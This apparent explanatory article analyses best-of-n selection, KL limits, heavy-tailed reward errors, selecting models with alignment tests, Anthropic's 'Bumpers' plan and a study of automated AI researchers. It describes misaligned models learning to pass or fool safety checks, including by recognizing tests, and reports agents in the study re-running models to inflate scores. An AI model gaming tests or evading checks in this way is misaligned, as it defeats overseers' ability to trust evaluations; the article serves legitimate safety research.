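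Both guarantees assume that unmeasured effects are only harmful. Suppose one model in a thousand does $1 million of unmeasured good and another in a thousand does $1 million of harm, so a blind pick breaks even on average. If the score favours the harmful models and penalizes the good ones, best-of-ten could have an expected loss of about $10,000. The blind pick's expected loss is zero, so no multiple of it bounds that loss. If unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only the blind pick has a guarantee. If the possible harm is small and bounded, there is little reason not to take the top scorer.

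The guarantee is also useless when serious faults are common in the base distribution. If one model in five has a serious fault, the bound for best-of-10 selection is 200%, which rules nothing out. Ten independent draws would include at least one faulty model 89% of the time.

### A limit on KL divergence allows much more

Best-of-100 has a divergence of at most 3.62 nats. Another way of optimizing could have exactly the same divergence and make a rare outcome common. For example, a policy could produce the outcome with probability x and otherwise behave just like the base. Its divergence is:

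x · log(x/p) + (1−x) · log[(1−x)/(1−p)]

Setting this to 3.62 nats and solving for x gives the highest probability that the divergence allows.

| Base probability of the outcome | Highest probability under best-of-100 | Highest probability under any policy with 3.62 nats |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 10% | 62% |
| One in a million | 0.01% | 31% |
| One in a billion | 0.00001% | 20% |

If an outcome becomes a thousand times rarer in the base distribution, the limit on its probability under best-of-100 selection also falls a thousandfold. But this barely protects against a policy limited only by KL divergence. The logarithm of the density ratio rises by only 6.9, and the policy can offset this by producing the outcome somewhat less often. We can therefore infer little about rare disasters from knowing that training stayed within 4 nats, but a good deal from knowing that the team chose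 among 100 models.

### Heavy-tailed scoring errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(sx) · Pr(X > x) grows without limit for every positive s. Financial returns are a familiar example. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a score is heavy-tailed under the base, some distribution has an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the base.

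The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of scoring above it to c/t, for some constant c. These outcomes score more than t, so the average rises by about c or more. The divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/Pr(X > t)). For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, the logarithm grows as fast as t, and the divergence approaches c.

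Take c = 10 and a base with an average score of zero.

| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | Divergence if the old chance was 1/t³ | Divergence if the old chance was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

In every row the average score rises by at least 10 points. If true reward is normally distributed, its gain is at most σ√(2K), or 0.55σ at 0.15 nats and 0.02σ at 0.0003 nats. For other light-tailed rewards the limit can be higher, but Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain still shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The score can therefore rise arbitrarily high with essentially no gain in true reward. The resulting policy behaves like the base nearly all the time and very occasionally does something that earns an enormous score.

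In the row with a threshold of 1,000, an outcome's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred, a density ratio of ten million. Best-of-n can't produce an increase that large at any practical n. The best of ten could raise the probability at most tenfold, to one in a hundred million.

If the scoring error is independent of true reward, best-of-n can't lower average true reward, however heavy the error's tail. Among draws with the same error, those with higher true reward score higher and are more likely to be selected. Selection also favours some errors over others, but this doesn't change average true reward because the errors are independent of it.

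As n grows, though, the gain can disappear. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with that of true reward, and a few technical conditions hold, the average true reward of samples that score above a threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. Best-of-n amounts to a mixture of such selections, with thresholds that rise with n, so its average true reward also returns to the base average.

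Suppose the testing software fails for one model in a hundred, regardless of quality, and records a meaningless score higher than any real one. If this happens to any of the n models, the winner is a random model; otherwise selection works normally. With normally distributed quality and no other noise, the winner's expected lead over the average model is 0.99^n times what it would be without the failures.

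| n | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain in true quality | 1.39σ | 1.53σ | 1.36σ | 0.92σ | 0.02σ |

A team could avoid this by checking implausible scores, or by using a score with a fixed maximum, such as test accuracy. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping can backfire when extreme values are real. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

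They also checked whether existing reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 responses from the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2 with the reward model Starling, and the scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring text found strings that Llama would almost never write. A model that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it can't rule out rare extreme scores.

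Light tails alone don't explain why reward models become overoptimized. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on true reward. In one of their examples, true reward V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact when V is above 1 or below −1, but has noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 when V is in between. The highest scores then come almost entirely from outcomes with V between −1 and 1. As optimization increases, true reward levels off near 1, because the noisy outcomes with V closest to 1 are the most likely to score very highly. Kwa and colleagues say instead that it returns to 0. Either way, the gain stops even though the noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward.

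### What happens with unlimited optimization

As n grows very large, best-of-n approaches an agent that finds the highest-scoring outcome. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study such an agent, which knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a fixed proxy for its designer's preferences. They call the proxy consequentialist because it scores outcomes rather than actions.

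Their argument compares two ways of knowing nothing about what the designer wants. An agent that acts at random does little good but also little harm, because causing a disaster takes skill. A highly capable agent that pursues an arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit it, which could well be disastrous. For a proxy to keep a capable agent above a chosen safety level, it must carry at least this much information about the designer's preferences:

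(1/a) · D(v‖b)

Here *v* is the safety level on a scale from 0 to 1, and *b* is the value of optimizing an arbitrary goal, plus half its standard deviation. D(*v*‖*b*) is the KL divergence, in bits, between coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and *b*, and *a* is the largest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one specific outcome. When *a* is small, the proxy has to describe many safe outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be impossible in the agent's environment.

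How prohibitive this is depends on the numbers. With v = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a equal to one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many preference datasets. But in Marklund and colleagues' example of an agent that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their main theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. They prove a version in which similar outcomes share a value, but argue that this wouldn't help much.

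An accompanying theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that limited optimization can still be useful. For any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy carrying no more than that amount that beats the best uninformed behaviour when optimized at the right strength under a KL penalty. The theorem assumes that, among uninformed policies that look equally good, some turn out better than others. It doesn't identify the right strength for a given proxy or show that the designer's existing proxy would work.

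The safety of best-of-n depends on the base probability of disaster. If the base causes disaster one time in a billion, the best of 1,000 candidates causes it at most one time in a million. But if each candidate is a capable agent trained hard on a bad proxy, most may be dangerous before the pick, and choosing among a few offers little protection.

### Selecting with an alignment test

The score can be a safety test. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas would produce an aligned model, meaning one that reliably pursues what its developers intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Some alignment researchers argue that it matters a great deal whether the developer uses this test to choose among finished models or puts it into the training objective.

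When the developer trains models from randomly chosen ideas, 18% of them pass, and half of those are aligned. Training until one passes takes 5.6 runs on average, and the KL divergence of the selected model's distribution from the candidates' distribution is log(1/0.18), or 1.7 nats.

Now suppose the developer changes the training objective to penalize failing the test. A small change in weights may be enough to make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned. Training may then only teach misaligned models to pass, leaving the share of aligned models at 10%.

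| Kind of model | Share of candidates | After retraining until a pass | After training against the test, if it only teaches models to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, passes | 9% | 50% | 10% |
| Aligned, fails | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Misaligned, passes | 9% | 50% | 90% |
| Misaligned, fails | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence from the candidates | 0 nats | 1.7 nats | 2.1 nats |

(The divergences count only movement between the four kinds, so the change in the models' weights may be much larger.)

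The two divergences are close, but the outcomes are very different. Retraining until a model passes the test removes the failures and leaves the ratio between the two kinds of passing model unchanged. Training against the test can change that ratio, because it turns failing models into passing ones.

If a second test were as good as the first and its mistakes were unrelated, 90% of the models that passed both would be aligned. Getting such a model to pass both would take 11 training runs on average. Running the same test again would help much less, because a misaligned model that passed it once would probably pass again.

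### Objections to selecting with a test

The calculation assumes that each training idea has its own independent chance of working. Real ideas come from the same community, use similar data and may succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned with probability 50%. If the first model fails and the second passes, the second is aligned with probability 10%, and a model that passes after two failures is aligned with probability of about 1%. The probability falls because each failure is evidence that none of the ideas work.

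The same warning applies in a less extreme case, where it is equally likely that each idea has a 20% chance of working or that none works. A model that passes on the first attempt then has a 50% chance of being aligned. The chance falls to 38% if the first pass comes on the fifth attempt, and to 21% if it comes on the tenth. People who favour testing accept that it helps only where some ideas work and others don't, but they think this is the likely situation even if alignment is fairly easy. The number of failed attempts is evidence, so a developer should report it along with the pass.

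Another objection is that aligned models may be rarer than 10% and tests weaker than 90%. If 1% of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. With the 90% test, the chance is 8%. A second, independent 90% test would raise it to 45%, but getting a model that passes both would take about 56 training runs on average. Supporters of testing concede that selection can't make up for a training recipe this poor, although several decent tests together might be as effective as one very good one.

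Developers also use earlier results to decide what to try next, rather than drawing ideas at random, and often aim for the highest score instead of any passing one. Each round then starts from the last winner, so the limits on the density ratio multiply across rounds. The reply is that such searches still overfit much less than training does. This fits the results on hyperparameter tuning, where most searches kept nearly all of their gains, but none of those searches involved models that might try to fool the test.

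Critics also dispute the assumption that training against a test can't produce more aligned models. The odds of alignment after a pass are:

odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes / chance that a misaligned model passes)

Training against the test may reduce the second factor to 1, making the test useless, but it may also raise the first. In the example, training does better if it raises the share of aligned models above 50%. That might happen if the training takes place early, before a model is capable enough to fake the right behaviour. Whether misaligned models become aligned or just learn to pass also depends on what else the training objective rewards, and closeness in weights doesn't determine which happens.

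If a developer can afford only one run, that run has an 82% chance of failing the test, and the developer may feel pressure to release the model anyway. Critics suggest using cheap trial runs to learn which ideas produce aligned models, then building those ideas into the recipe. This can improve the recipe, but it also adds another round of selection on the same test.

### Bumpers

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay from Anthropic, sets out a plan based on repeated testing for the first AI systems with expert-level abilities. The developer runs many largely independent checks during fine-tuning, including adversarial testing and examination of the model's internal workings. If a check finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier point in fine-tuning and tries again. The developer stops when the model passes every check, or when repeated failures show that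 the plan needs to change.

The essay concedes that each loop applies some selection pressure against the checks, and that a model that passes after many loops may only have learned to evade them. With excellent versions of all the proposed checks, thousands of loops might do little harm. With only two or three checks and bad luck, a handful could be enough to cause failure.

A rough calculation supports those figures. Suppose each check misses a misaligned model one time in ten, and the checks make independent mistakes. Two checks both miss one misaligned model in 100, so over five loops with misaligned models, the chance that one gets through is about 5%. Six checks all miss one in a million, so the chance over 1,000 such loops is about 0.1%.

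That calculation depends most on the checks being independent. If one misaligned model in 1,000 can fool all six at once, perhaps by recognizing when it is under test, the chance that at least one does so over 1,000 loops is 63%. The calculation also assumes that each new model is as likely to fool the checks as the last. Removing a symptom without its cause makes the next model more likely to fool them, which is why Anthropic emphasizes finding the cause. The essay also proposes adding new checks late in the process and having a team try to build misaligned models that pass all the checks. If the team fails, that is only weak evidence that the checks work, because there are many other ways for a model to be misaligned.

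### Automated researchers and held-out benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reports a large experiment in selecting on safety tests. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods that reduce ten known problems in small language models, such as deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a model with each one for about half an hour, and saw the model's score on three to five safety benchmarks. They shared results and built on one another's code, so later methods came from earlier winners.

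The score was the geometric mean of how far each benchmark had moved from its starting level towards a perfect result, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A method that closed half of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected code that used benchmark data.

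Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each problem hidden from the agents. The method with the highest score on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one for all ten problems. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the chosen method's score on it was no longer unbiased. The final test was Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every problem. When agents optimized a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize.

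This is good evidence that selecting on several varied tests can produce real improvements. For some problems, though, the hidden benchmark was close to the visible ones. The hidden benchmark for power seeking, for example, used other games from the same collection.

The agents' winning methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven problems where the researchers proposed ideas. But each winning method was the best of about 150, so its score is biased upwards, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. On a benchmark of 200 questions, luck alone could lift the best of 150 equally good methods by up to about 9 points, although averaging over several benchmarks reduces this. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing scores.

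The agents exploited that luck themselves. A second monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had re-run the same model to try for a better score. Re-running a model doesn't improve it, but reporting the best of several runs raises the score. One of these re-runs reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none was among the methods the study reported.

Selection also favored methods that lowered general ability, in some cases by nearly as much as the rules allowed. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it significantly lowered a model's score on any of three general tests. With 200 or 300 questions per test, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points could pass. The winning methods lowered scores on an instruction-following test for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

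In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. It made more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, and the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The audit score also guided the search, so the 65% is the best score from repeated tries on the same kind of test.
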